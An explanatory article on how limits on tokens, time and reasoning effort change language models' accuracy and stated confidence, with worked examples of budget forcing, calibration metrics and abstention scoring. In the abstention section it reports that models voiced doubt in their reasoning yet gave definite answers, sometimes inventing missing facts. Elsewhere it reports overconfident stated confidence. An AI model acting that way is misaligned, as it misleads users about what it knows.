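# How limits on computation and time change AI behaviour and reported confidence

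## How computation is limited and how confidence is measured

Limits on computation and time restrict how much processing an AI system can do before it answers or acts. Operators impose them because processing costs money, users dislike waiting, and some systems control equipment or play games that keep running while the system computes. A limit can change the system's answer, its error rate, and the confidence it reports. Accuracy can fall while reported confidence stays the same, so the user gets no warning that errors have become more likely.

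Most of the evidence concerns language models, programs that read and write text in tokens (words or pieces of words). Interest in limiting their computation grew after the 2024 release of OpenAI's o1, a model that scored better on hard problems by writing at length before it answered.

### From chain of thought to answer

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Each token therefore takes about one pass through the network. A model that writes 5,000 tokens before answering does far more computation than one that answers immediately, and it can build on what it has written.

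Developers train reasoning models to exploit this. These models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey of research on how these models work internally, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) report that the improvement comes from the longer text and not from deeper computation on each token. If that is right, a limit on tokens restricts what makes reasoning models better.

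One special marker opens the chain of thought and another closes it. Hu and colleagues describe a typical chain in which the model defines the problem, breaks it into parts, repeatedly goes back over its work and reaches a final decision. In this last step, the decision stage, the closing marker appears and the next tokens commit the model to an answer.

That marker doesn't have to appear at any particular point. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) ended a chain of thought at successive positions and recorded the answer and confidence each time. In their example, the model gave the correct answer, "Cleisthenes", at every position, but its confidence rose after it checked a detail and dropped when it raised Pericles as an alternative. Stopping early can therefore change the confidence without changing the answer.

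However, the chain does not record everything the network computes. Hu and colleagues review cases where the written reasoning and the internal computation differ. Cutting the text short removes material the model could have used, but it does not show what the network had already computed.

### Six kinds of limit

Experiments restrict a model in quite different ways, and results from one kind of limit do not automatically carry over to another.

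| Limit | What it restricts | Does the model's input state it? | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced token budget | Tokens in the chain of thought, or in the whole output | Usually not | Software closes the chain, or the output breaks off |
| Prompt asking for brevity | Nothing directly | Yes | The model may simply run over |
| Effort setting | The general amount of reasoning | Depends on the provider | There is no fixed point to reach |
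| Wall-clock deadline | Seconds | Depends on the experiment | The system discards a late answer |
| Step limit | Actions or rounds of processing | Depends on the experiment | The attempt ends |
| Information limit | Evidence available for the decision | The missing evidence is simply absent | The system decides on what it has |

### Budget forcing

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced budget forcing, the usual way to enforce a token budget. It enforces an upper limit as follows.

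1. The experimenter sets a maximum, say 2,000 tokens, and the model begins its chain of thought as usual.
2. Software counts the tokens. If the model closes the chain before the limit, the answer follows and nothing else happens.
3. If the count reaches the limit first, software appends the closing marker, optionally with the words "Final Answer:".
4. The model continues from text that now looks like a completed chain of thought, and so writes the best answer it has.

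Budget forcing can also lengthen the chain. When the model produces the closing marker too soon, software suppresses it and appends the word "Wait". In an example from Muennighoff and colleagues, the model counted two r's in "raspberry", then rechecked the word after "Wait" was added and corrected its answer to three. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, lengthening the chain raised their model's score from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems. Suppressing the marker too often sent the model into repetitive loops.

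*Is That Your Final Answer?* (Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme, 2025) applied both halves of the procedure, so every chain ran to its budget and then stopped. A plain cap still lets the model finish early on easy questions. If a question needs 900 tokens and the budget is 8,000, the model stops at 900 under a plain cap, but the combined procedure makes it continue for another 7,100.

When the chain of thought and the answer share one token budget, a long chain can use it up before any answer appears. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested a shared limit of 512 tokens on 1,319 school-level mathematics problems. Accuracy was 99.0% when the chain finished by itself and 31.8% when the limit cut it off. This gap probably overstates the harm from cutting chains off, since harder problems tend to need longer chains and would have produced more errors anyway.

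Reserving tokens for the answer seems to help. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) compared a total allowance of 512 tokens with a version that ended the reasoning at 512 tokens and allowed 1,500 more for the answer. The second version cut off fewer outputs and gave more usable answers in 9 of 12 combinations of model and task. But it both forced the reasoning to end and raised the total allowance, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

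### Prompts and effort settings

Asking a model to be brief is easier than enforcing a limit, but much less reliable. Muennighoff and colleagues put a maximum number of tokens in the prompt and found that the model kept within it in two of five evaluation runs. Their model could not reliably count its own tokens, even after being trained to do so. They then asked for a maximum number of steps of about 100 tokens each, and the model kept to the limit in three of five runs. When the prompt allowed fewer steps, the model wrote longer ones, so the total number of tokens hardly changed. Budget forcing kept within the limit in all five runs, though for an upper limit the method almost guarantees this. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) also found that, on programming tasks, models do not reliably keep to an explicit budget in the prompt, and that forcing the transition to the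 answer gives stronger control.

An effort setting is a control from the provider that guides how much a model reasons without setting an exact number of tokens. Anthropic's *Effort*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, defines it as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Lower effort also means fewer and shorter calls to outside tools, so it can change what an agent does as well as how long it reasons. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, software writes the effort value into the prompt, and at low effort the model may skip the chain of thought on simple tasks.

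The same effort label can stand for very different amounts of reasoning. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), reasoning tokens never fell as effort rose, but each model's highest average ranged from 1,076 tokens per trial for Claude Opus 4.6 to 7,611 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work with company data, lists several labels that duplicate others. On the model Kimi K3, for instance, a request for medium effort runs at high, so the two levels can't be used to measure the effect of effort.

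More reasoning effort does not guarantee better answers either. *CaveBench* (2026) tested two models at low, medium and high effort on 200 questions, each about a sequence of six events. For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, average reasoning length rose from 472 to 1,218 to 3,287 tokens, and the share of sequences it got entirely right on the first attempt rose from 59.5% to 67% to 73%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash improved from 14% at low effort to 20.5% at medium, then fell to 6% at high. Its reasoning was only about 9% longer at high effort than at medium, so length alone probably does not explain the fall.

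### Seconds, steps and information

The number of tokens a model can write before a wall-clock deadline depends on how many requests the system is handling. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) estimate that an answer of n tokens meets a deadline of s seconds when n ≤ r(s − t₀), where t₀ is the time in seconds before the first token appears and r is the number of tokens the model then writes per second. They ran an open model on a single processor with a 45-second deadline. There was time for about 1,500 tokens per answer with 8 simultaneous requests, and about 600 with 56. If an answer is late, their system ignores it and runs a fallback action chosen in advance.

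A step limit caps the number of actions an agent can take when operating a computer or, in some image-recognition networks, the number of rounds of internal processing. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of computer-using agents, gave ten models at most 20 steps per round. Raising the effort setting from low to high helped five models, left four unchanged, and harmed Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose success rate dropped from 13.5% to 3.0%. At high effort, repetitive reasoning loops used up its steps, and it reached the limit in 91.9% of the rounds it failed.

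An information limit restricts how much evidence a model receives, but not how long it can reason. Barazandeh and colleagues, for example, gave their models one, three or five measurements of a laboratory sample before asking for a decision. A model that answers wrongly after one measurement may have reasoned well from poor evidence, so errors under this kind of limit need to be interpreted differently from errors after a truncated chain of reasoning.

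### Limits that the model's input states

Suppose software cuts off a model's chain of thought at 2,000 tokens and the model isn't told about the limit. It writes the same first 2,000 tokens it would have written with no limit, which might be the first fifth of an approach that needs 10,000. The experiment then measures how far the model got before the cutoff. If the model is told about the limit, it can take a shorter route from the start, skip a check, or save room for the answer, so the experiment also measures how the model adapts.

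A model can lose much more accuracy when its reasoning is cut off than when it adapts by reasoning briefly. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) capped an ordinary reasoning model at 2,048 tokens, and its average accuracy fell from 62.4% to 31.9%, with 93.3% of attempts reaching the cap. Versions of the model trained to be brief used about the same number of tokens and stayed within 1.4 points of the original accuracy. These versions were not responding to a stated limit, but they show that a short chain of reasoning can be complete.

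Models count their own tokens badly, so stating a budget at the top of the prompt may not be enough to keep them within it. *BudgetThinker* (2025) inserts special tokens into the text during generation to remind the model of its budget, and trains the model to follow them. Averaged over the budgets tested, accuracy was 4.9% higher than with the comparison methods, and the model kept closer to the limit. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a similar commercial feature. The operator sets an allowance for a whole task, such as 100,000 tokens, and Claude receives a running count of what remains as it reasons and uses tools. Anthropic calls the allowance "a soft hint, not a hard cap". A separate setting, the maximum number of output tokens, enforces a hard limit.

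Stating a limit could also affect answers by itself. For example, a prompt that mentions a deadline might produce hastier answers even when there is plenty of time. Testing this requires varying the stated limit and the enforced limit separately. Barazandeh and colleagues made a partial check by comparing prompts that stated the real deadline with prompts that stated a 60-second limit, while enforcing the same real deadlines for both. The estimated value of the answers that arrived in time changed by at most 0.02, on a scale where a correct acceptance is worth about 1. The confidence intervals reach 0.048, so a modest effect remains possible.

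### When to stop

Computer scientists studied decisions under limited time long before language models existed. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy, and later Shlomo Zilberstein in 1996, worked on anytime algorithms, which can return a usable answer whenever they are interrupted and normally return a better one if given more time. Budget forcing makes a reasoning model behave somewhat like this, because software can force an answer at any token. However, more time does not guarantee a better answer, as Gemini's results in *CaveBench* illustrate.

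Rational metareasoning, which Barazandeh and colleagues trace to Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald (1991), supplies a rule for when to stop reasoning. An agent should continue while the expected improvement in its decision exceeds the loss from delay. Under this rule, further reasoning has no value if it could not change the action.

For example, a right answer might be worth 1 and a wrong one 0, with 0.05 subtracted for the delay from each additional 1,000 tokens.

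| Tokens spent | Chance of being right | Gain from the last 1,000 | Total cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | – | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 2,000 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 3,000 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

The third thousand tokens would raise the chance of a correct answer by 0.04, but the penalty for using them is 0.05, so the system should stop at 2,000 tokens even though its answer would still improve. A system that considers only the next thousand tokens can stop too early. If the chance were 0.50 at the start, 0.52 after a thousand tokens and 0.90 after two thousand, the system would stop immediately, because the first gain of 0.02 is smaller than the penalty, and it would miss the much larger second gain.

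Under a hard deadline, delay carries no penalty until the deadline passes, after which the answer is worth 0. At 2,000 tokens, the system in the earlier example has a 0.80 chance of being right. Suppose another 1,000 tokens would raise that chance to 0.84 but carry a 10% risk of missing the deadline. The chance of giving a correct answer in time would then be 0.9 × 0.84, or about 0.76, so it is better to answer now.

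People may also follow something like a stopping rule. In evidence accumulation, a standard model of human decisions, noisy evidence adds up until it reaches a threshold that triggers a response. Both people and AI systems need some estimate of how good their current answer is to decide when to stop. A badly overconfident AI model will underestimate the benefit of more reasoning and stop too early.

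### Measures of confidence

Two common measures of a language model's confidence are stated confidence and answer probability. Stated confidence is what the model reports in words or numbers when asked. Yoon and colleagues had models choose among ten categories, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". Answer probability is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. Jurayj and colleagues computed it by adding the logarithms of the token probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. For example, an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98 has an answer probability of about 0.84.

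A model's stated confidence can differ from the probability it assigned to its answer. For example, it may write "95%" after an answer to which it assigned a probability of 0.6. Answer probability also tends to fall as answers get longer, because there are more probabilities to multiply. Jurayj and colleagues avoided that problem by using competition problems whose answers all have three digits. Measuring answer probability also requires access to the model's output probabilities, which companies often withhold, so much of the research relies on stated confidence.

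Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the actual share of correct answers. The simplest summary is the overconfidence gap, mean confidence minus accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) first sorts answers into groups of similar confidence and then averages the size of the gap across groups, weighted by how many answers each contains:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |c_g − a_g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g, N is the total number of answers, c_g is the group's mean confidence, and a_g is its accuracy.

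For example, a model answers twenty questions. It reports 90% confidence in ten answers and 60% in the other ten, and gets six right in each group. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.30 in the first group and 0 in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. Mean confidence is 0.75 and accuracy is 0.60, so the overconfidence gap is also 0.15.

The match is no accident, since all the error in this example points the same way. Now let the model get nine right in the 60% group. That group is underconfident by 0.30, the other is still overconfident by 0.30, and the overall gap cancels to zero while the ECE rises to 0.30. Cancelling can only shrink the overall gap. The gap is the weighted sum of the group differences with their signs, whereas ECE adds up their sizes, and the size of a sum is never greater than the sum of the sizes:

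|mean confidence − accuracy| = |Σ (n_g / N)(c_g − a_g)| ≤ Σ (n_g / N)|c_g − a_g| = ECE

ECE cannot be smaller than the absolute overconfidence gap if both are calculated from the same answers and confidence values. Readers can use this to check published figures. If a paper reports a gap of 0.20 and an ECE of 0.12, the two figures must use different sets of answers or different ways of assigning confidence to a group, or one of them is wrong.

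A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help identify wrong answers. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. In the original example of twenty answers, the AUROC is 0.5 because the proportion of right answers is the same at both confidence levels.

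AUROC ignores the level of confidence, so halving every confidence figure leaves it unchanged. Yoon and colleagues also found a case in which it made the weaker method look better than it was. On multiple-choice questions, some models without long reasoning reported 95% confidence if the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% if they had to choose the nearest one. These two levels, both very high, were enough for a good AUROC because the answer options gave the models a hint about whether they were right.

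The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The score depends on both the level of confidence and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but it combines the two in one number. The original twenty answers score 0.285. A constant confidence of 60% would score 0.24, which is better than the model's more varied confidence achieved.

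The effect of these errors depends on how a system may use its confidence. Jurayj and colleagues let models abstain (decline to answer) when their confidence falls below a threshold. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and abstaining earns nothing, then answering has a positive expected score when the chance of being right exceeds k / (k + 1). With k = 5, the threshold is about 0.83. The model in the example would answer all ten questions it gave 90%, get six right and four wrong, and score −14 points. If it had reported 60% for them, it would have abstained and scored zero.

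Limits on computation complicate all of these measures. If a tighter limit lowers accuracy from 0.70 to 0.50 and the model still reports 0.80 confidence, the overconfidence gap triples from 0.10 to 0.30 only because accuracy fell. Outputs that are cut off often contain neither an answer nor a confidence figure. Excluding them leaves mostly questions with short reasoning chains, which tend to be easier, and can make a model under a tight limit look better calibrated than it is on the full set.

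## Competition mathematics under a token limit

If a limit stops a model before it finishes a problem, its confidence should drop along with its accuracy, so that a user or program can decide not to rely on the answer. Jurayj and colleagues tested whether confidence drops in this way on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest of 30 problems for strong high-school students.

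The experiment used two open models with 32 billion parameters each: s1-32B, which Muennighoff and colleagues built to demonstrate budget forcing, and DeepSeek-R1-32B, which learned from the output of the much larger reasoning model R1. Budget forcing held every chain of thought to an exact length, from 500 to 8,000 tokens in steps of 100. At each budget, software accepted the answer if its probability exceeded a threshold of 0, 0.5 or 0.95, and otherwise abstained. This check came after the model had answered, so the threshold could not influence the reasoning.

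### Accuracy and the number of answers

With a threshold of 0, the models answered every question, and accuracy rose consistently as the budget increased. Jurayj and colleagues published their results as curves without a table, so the direction of each change is clearer than its size.

At a threshold of 0.95, by contrast, models with small budgets rarely answered, but the few answers they gave were very accurate. With larger budgets they answered more often, and the accuracy of those answers sometimes fell. The plots count accuracy as zero when a model answers nothing, so a curve can jump from zero to a high value as soon as one correct answer passes the threshold, even if the model's reasoning has not suddenly improved.

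As the token budget grew, DeepSeek-R1-32B became more confident on average in its correct answers, even though these included newly solved problems that might have been harder and could have lowered the average. The confidence of s1-32B separated its right and wrong answers less clearly.

A model can solve more problems while its accuracy on the questions it answers falls, because the set of questions it answers changes. Here is an invented example with a threshold of 0.95.

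| Budget | Answered | Right | Wrong | Accuracy among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 8,000 tokens | 15 | 13 | 2 | 87% |

If the first four answers stay the same, the larger budget adds eleven answers, of which nine are right. That 82% accuracy is excellent for problems the model could not attempt before, but it lowers the average because the first four answers were 100% accurate. In general, if a model has given n answers with accuracy a and then adds m answers with accuracy q, the new accuracy is (na + mq) / (n + m), which is lower than a whenever q is lower than a.

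Long reasoning could also have caused the fall by leading a model to abandon correct answers. This may have happened on individual problems, but it can't have been the main effect, since accuracy over all 30 problems kept rising. The fall does show a weakness in the confidence measure. Accuracy among answers above 0.95 can only drop if some of those answers are wrong, so the extra reasoning must sometimes have left a model very confident in a mistake.

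### When a wrong answer costs points

Accuracy alone is a poor measure when a system can abstain, because it could answer one easy question, skip the other 29 and score 100%. Jurayj and colleagues therefore scored the same answers under three schemes, all of which give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining. A wrong answer loses no points under "Exam Odds", 1 point under "Jeopardy Odds" (named after the wagers in the American quiz show) and 20 points under "High-Stakes Odds".

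Let p be the probability that an answer is right and k the penalty for a wrong one. The expected score from answering is p − k(1 − p), which is above zero when p > k / (k + 1).

With no penalty for a wrong answer, any positive chance of being right justifies answering. With a penalty of 1, the chance must exceed 1/2, and with the penalty of 20 in High-Stakes Odds, it must exceed 20/21, or about 0.952. The strictest threshold in the experiment, 0.95, is therefore slightly too low for High-Stakes Odds, even for a perfectly calibrated model.

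Suppose a model has a 0.40 chance of solving a problem correctly after 1,000 tokens and would have a 0.85 chance after 8,000.

| Scheme | Answering pays if p exceeds | Expected score at 1,000 tokens | Expected score at 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam Odds | 0 | +0.40 | +0.85 |
| Jeopardy Odds | 0.50 | −0.20, so abstain | +0.70 |
| High-Stakes Odds | 0.952 | −11.60, so abstain | −2.15, so abstain |

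Under Jeopardy Odds, a model does better to abstain on the short budget and answer on the long one. Being able to abstain also makes the short budget less harmful. A model that always answers gains 0.90 points from the extra 7,000 tokens, while one that can abstain gains only 0.70 because it avoids a 0.20-point loss on the short budget. This depends on the model's confidence being roughly accurate, since an overconfident model would answer when it should abstain.

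In the invented results for 15 answers, moving from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens raises the Jeopardy score from 4 to 11, because the additional answers are right 82% of the time and the score rises if more than half of them are right. The same change lowers the High-Stakes Odds score from 4 to −27.

In the real experiment, a threshold of 0.95 greatly improved both models' Jeopardy scores compared with answering everything. When the models answered every question, they improved at a similar rate as the budget grew, but at a threshold of 0.95 DeepSeek-R1-32B did substantially better than s1-32B at larger budgets. Because ordinary accuracy doesn't show this difference, Jurayj and colleagues argue that researchers should report Jeopardy scores alongside it.

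They do not claim that 0.95 is the best threshold for Jeopardy Odds. It would be far too strict for a calibrated model, which would discard an answer with a 0.80 chance of being right even though its expected score is +0.60. If 0.95 beat 0.5 on a large set of problems, that would suggest the model was overconfident. The payoffs also leave out the cost of tokens, so they cannot show whether a larger budget is worth paying for.

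### The limits of thirty problems

In a set of 30 AIME problems, each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model's true accuracy on such problems is 50%, the 95% margin of error on its score is about plus or minus 18 points. The margin is wider for accuracy on only the questions it answered, because there are fewer of them.

Testing 76 budgets adds much less evidence than 76 independent tests would. Jurayj and colleagues generated the chains at temperature 0, a setting at which the software always picks the most probable token, so a 2,000-token chain is essentially the beginning of the 8,000-token chain for the same problem. The smooth curves show how 30 attempts per model developed.

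The small number of problems affects results under High-Stakes Odds most. A model that answers all 30 problems and gets two wrong scores 28 − 40 = −12, so no model can finish above zero with more than one mistake. A single problem can therefore determine whether a model looks safe or dangerous. To establish with 95% confidence that a model's accuracy exceeds 20/21, an evaluator would need to see 62 right answers and no errors, which is more than twice the number of problems in the contest.

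Older AIME exams provide more problems. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, a 2026 paper on enforced reasoning budgets, drew 200 problems from a collection of 933 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024. But old problems and their solutions have been public for years, and a model may have seen them in training. A model that remembers an answer needs few tokens to give it and could report high confidence, which would make a short budget look less harmful than it is.

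Jurayj and colleagues picked AIME because it showed the most consistent gains from longer reasoning. That makes it a sensible place to look for an effect of the token budget, but it gives little idea of how large the effect would be for medical or legal questions, where longer reasoning may help much less.

### What s1 achieved with budget forcing

Muennighoff and colleagues developed s1-32B while looking for the simplest method that would make a model improve with more reasoning. They further trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an existing open model, on only 1,000 questions with worked chains of thought. They report that s1-32B beat o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, by up to 27% on competition mathematics. Budget forcing accounted for two of the 17 AIME 2024 problems that s1-32B solved.

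Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, argues that most of the apparent benefit of larger token budgets comes from cutting chains of thought short at smaller budgets. Any model does worse when it has to answer early, so a plot of accuracy against budget slopes upwards even if the model gains nothing beyond its natural stopping point. Wu found such slopes in four models, including two with no training on long chains. s1-32B could still give correct answers with a third of its original output, probably because long chains often reach the answer early and then go over it again. The models with short chains began to lose correct answers once the limit was about 100 tokens below what they needed.

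Making s1-32B continue past its stopping point was much less dependable. In the outputs that Muennighoff and colleagues released, Wu found one problem that the model solved after one added "Wait" but not after two, and another that it solved after two but not after one. Accuracy rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth. A gain of two problems is small next to changes like these, so it is weak evidence that s1-32B improves when forced to continue.

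The same doubt applies to the upper end of the curves from Jurayj and colleagues, who also added "Wait" whenever a chain ended before reaching its token budget. Wu tested what appears to be the same DeepSeek model and got 77.8% accuracy with zero, one, or two additions. The model's answer stayed the same about 98% of the time. In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), forced continuation lowered the AIME 2024 accuracy of a smaller related model from 54.4% to 50.1%. The rise in accuracy up to 8,000 tokens therefore probably comes mainly from letting unfinished chains run longer, rather than from prolonging finished ones.

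### Newer models at the same budgets

AIME no longer separates the best models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Vals AI's *AIME* (2026) leaderboard in April 2026 with 98.13%. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, has stopped running the test on new releases because scores have saturated. Small open models have also outscored s1-32B. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-4B, with about an eighth as many parameters as s1-32B, scored 78.8% on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025.

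But Qwen3.5-4B needed a limit of 64,000 tokens to do it. The table compares its accuracy at smaller limits with that of a version that Zavidnyi and colleagues trained further on mathematics, capping every attempt at 8,000 tokens.

| Token limit | Original model's outputs cut off | Original model's accuracy | Accuracy after training with an 8,000-token cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 100% | 0.3% | 22.7% |
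| 8,000 | 95% | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 67% | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 33% | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 7% | 78.8% | 56.5% |

Most of these accuracy figures have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, but the original model is clearly far worse at 8,000 tokens than s1-32B was, although it is far better with a generous limit. Part of the gap comes from the method, since this test cut off the output, while budget forcing makes the model give an answer. When Zavidnyi and colleagues forced an answer at 4,000 tokens, accuracy rose by only 8.9 points on AIME but by 56.2 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the science questions, the model had often reached an answer or could make a good guess from the options, whereas in competition mathematics it usually hadn't solved the problem yet.

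The capped training produced a model that reasons briefly and gains nothing from limits above 16,000 tokens. A similar model, trained with a 4,000-token cap, also did no better on AIME at the largest limit when it was forced to continue with "Wait". The effect of a token limit on accuracy thus depends heavily on the lengths used in a model's training, and the curves for two models from early 2025 can't be applied to their successors. A model like the original Qwen3.5-4B might have to abstain on nearly every problem at 8,000 tokens if its answer probability reflected how far it was from a solution.

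### Questions with no correct answer

Every AIME problem has an answer, so a model's only reason to abstain is that its answer may be wrong. Users also ask questions that leave out a necessary fact or rest on a false premise. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether models decline to answer such questions. They cut off the reasoning of s1.1, a later version of s1, at five points between 512 and 4,096 tokens. Larger budgets raised accuracy on answerable questions, but the model did not abstain on more of the unanswerable questions in one set of school mathematics problems, and it abstained on fewer in another.

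This result and the apparently opposite one from Jurayj and colleagues come from experiments that measure different things. On AIME, software abstained for the model whenever the answer probability was low. In *AbstentionBench*, the model had to say in its final answer that it could not respond, and a second language model, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time, judged whether it had done so. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models often expressed doubt in their chains of thought and then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing fact. They suspect that training rewards definite answers. More tokens may help a model work out a solution without making it more likely to notice that no solution exists.

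A single confidence threshold may not be enough to limit both wrong answers and attempts to answer unanswerable questions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used one score for whether a question can be answered and another for whether the answer is right. It set limits of 15% on the rate of answering unanswerable questions and 50% on the rate of wrong answers. For a model with 8 billion parameters, separate thresholds on the two scores met both limits while keeping 75% of the correct answers, compared with 31% for a single threshold on answer confidence.

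Jurayj and colleagues' method doesn't work when a company withholds token probabilities, but a developer can ask the model for its confidence instead. *I-CALM* (2026) does this with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and also states the payoffs in the prompt so the model can consider them. Its main test uses factual questions about obscure subjects and does not vary a reasoning budget. Under a token limit, a model prompted this way would abstain at the right moments only if its stated confidence fell when the limit interrupted its reasoning.

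## Stated confidence when a chain of thought is stopped early

On factual questions, cutting off a model's reasoning seems to raise its stated confidence, which should fall instead. Yoon and colleagues tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, apparently the same DeepSeek model that Jurayj and colleagues tested on AIME, by making it answer before writing any reasoning. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be unambiguous, it got 45.7% right, compared with 49.1% after a full chain of thought. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.359 without the chain and 0.195 with it.

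These figures also limit the model's mean confidence, which can't differ from its accuracy by more than the ECE. Mean confidence was therefore at most 0.457 + 0.359, or about 0.82, without the chain of thought, and at most 0.69 with it. The true means are probably close to these limits, because the model rarely reported confidence below 55% and most of its calibration error must have been overconfidence. If so, removing the reasoning lowered accuracy by about 3 points and raised mean confidence by about 13. A program that abstains when stated confidence is low would then have let more wrong answers through.

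### How the experiment measured confidence

Yoon and colleagues tested six reasoning models, built from four underlying models of about 32 billion parameters, and compared each with a counterpart built from the same underlying model. For five, the counterpart was a separate model not trained in long reasoning. The sixth was Qwen3 in thinking mode, and its counterpart was the same model with that mode switched off. Every model answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA test factual recall. The other four are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro, two difficult multiple-choice tests.

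Each model was prompted to work out an answer, assess its confidence step by step, and then choose one of ten classes, each covering ten percentage points. In ascending order, the classes are "Almost no chance", "Highly unlikely", "Chances are slight", "Unlikely" and "Less than even" below 50%, and "Better than even", "Likely", "Very good chance", "Highly likely" and "Almost certain" above it. Each class counts as its midpoint, so "Almost certain" is 95%.

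Three of the reasoning models rarely assessed their own confidence, even when prompted to. For these models, software added a sentence to the chain of thought that began the assessment, and the model continued from there. This extra round of processing might by itself have improved their calibration, so Yoon and colleagues gave the non-reasoning models a separate second turn to assess their confidence. On TriviaQA, the second turn barely changed the expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen2.5-Instruct, from 0.129 to 0.135, and worsened that of GLM-4 from 0.084 to 0.150.

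### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

Reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons, as measured by Brier score and AUROC. The number drops to 32 if a lower ECE is also required.

A bigger problem is that the preprint's tables give two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 Thinking, identical results to three decimal places on all six datasets. Two separate models are unlikely to match so exactly, so one set of figures is probably a copying error. Without these two, the reasoning models lead in 21 of 24 comparisons, or 20 if ECE counts as well. The general finding still holds, but it is based on four models.

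R1-Distill-Qwen was better calibrated on TriviaQA than Qwen2.5-Instruct, with an ECE of 0.042 compared with 0.129, although their accuracy was similar (72.7% and 71.8%). Qwen2.5-Instruct put more than 80% of its answers in the 85% and 95% confidence classes. R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range, and its confidence closely matched its accuracy above 60%.

R1-Distill-Qwen had a smaller and less secure lead in separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.782 against 0.769. When Yoon and colleagues sampled tokens at random according to their probabilities, as developers recommend for this model, its average AUROC fell to 0.767 and the lead disappeared. Its ECE remained lower.

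A reasoning model can be better calibrated than its ordinary counterpart even when it is less accurate. GLM-Z1, a reasoning model, answered 57.0% of the NonambigQA questions correctly, while its ordinary counterpart GLM-4 answered 64.0%, yet GLM-Z1 had the lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and the higher AUROC. Mean confidence was at most about 0.78 for GLM-Z1 and 0.89 for GLM-4. GLM-Z1's confidence was therefore probably about 11 points lower, more than the 7-point difference in accuracy, which may explain its better calibration.

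However, this case depends on how the model has to report its confidence. Yoon and colleagues repeated the test with only the verbal labels, and again with a probability the model could choose freely.

| Form of the confidence report | ECE, GLM-4 | ECE, GLM-Z1 | AUROC, GLM-4 | AUROC, GLM-Z1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten classes with ranges | 0.246 | 0.209 | 0.643 | 0.721 |
| Verbal labels alone | 0.222 | 0.143 | 0.672 | 0.719 |
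| Any probability | 0.217 | 0.306 | 0.702 | 0.784 |

GLM-Z1 separated right answers from wrong ones better than GLM-4 in all three versions. Its stated confidence was more accurate only when it chose from a list, and its ECE was considerably higher than GLM-4's when it could give any number. An operator who asks GLM-Z1 for a percentage and compares it with a fixed threshold can't count on the advantage in the first row.

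### Forcing an answer at points along the chain

To see how confidence develops during reasoning, Yoon and colleagues made eleven versions of each finished chain of thought, containing from 0% to 100% of its tokens in steps of 10%, always counted from the start. They ended each version with the marker that closes the chain and the word "Answer:", then recorded the model's answer and confidence class. They added only "Answer:" for the ordinary models. They used the two factual datasets because stopping the reasoning early changes accuracy little there, so accuracy can't explain much of any change in calibration.

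R1-Distill-Qwen became better calibrated as its chain of thought went on. On TriviaQA, its expected calibration error fell by an average of 0.007 with each further tenth of the chain and its AUROC rose by 0.008, while accuracy rose by only 0.003. On NonambigQA, the Brier scores of both R1-Distill-Qwen and GLM-Z1 improved along the chain.

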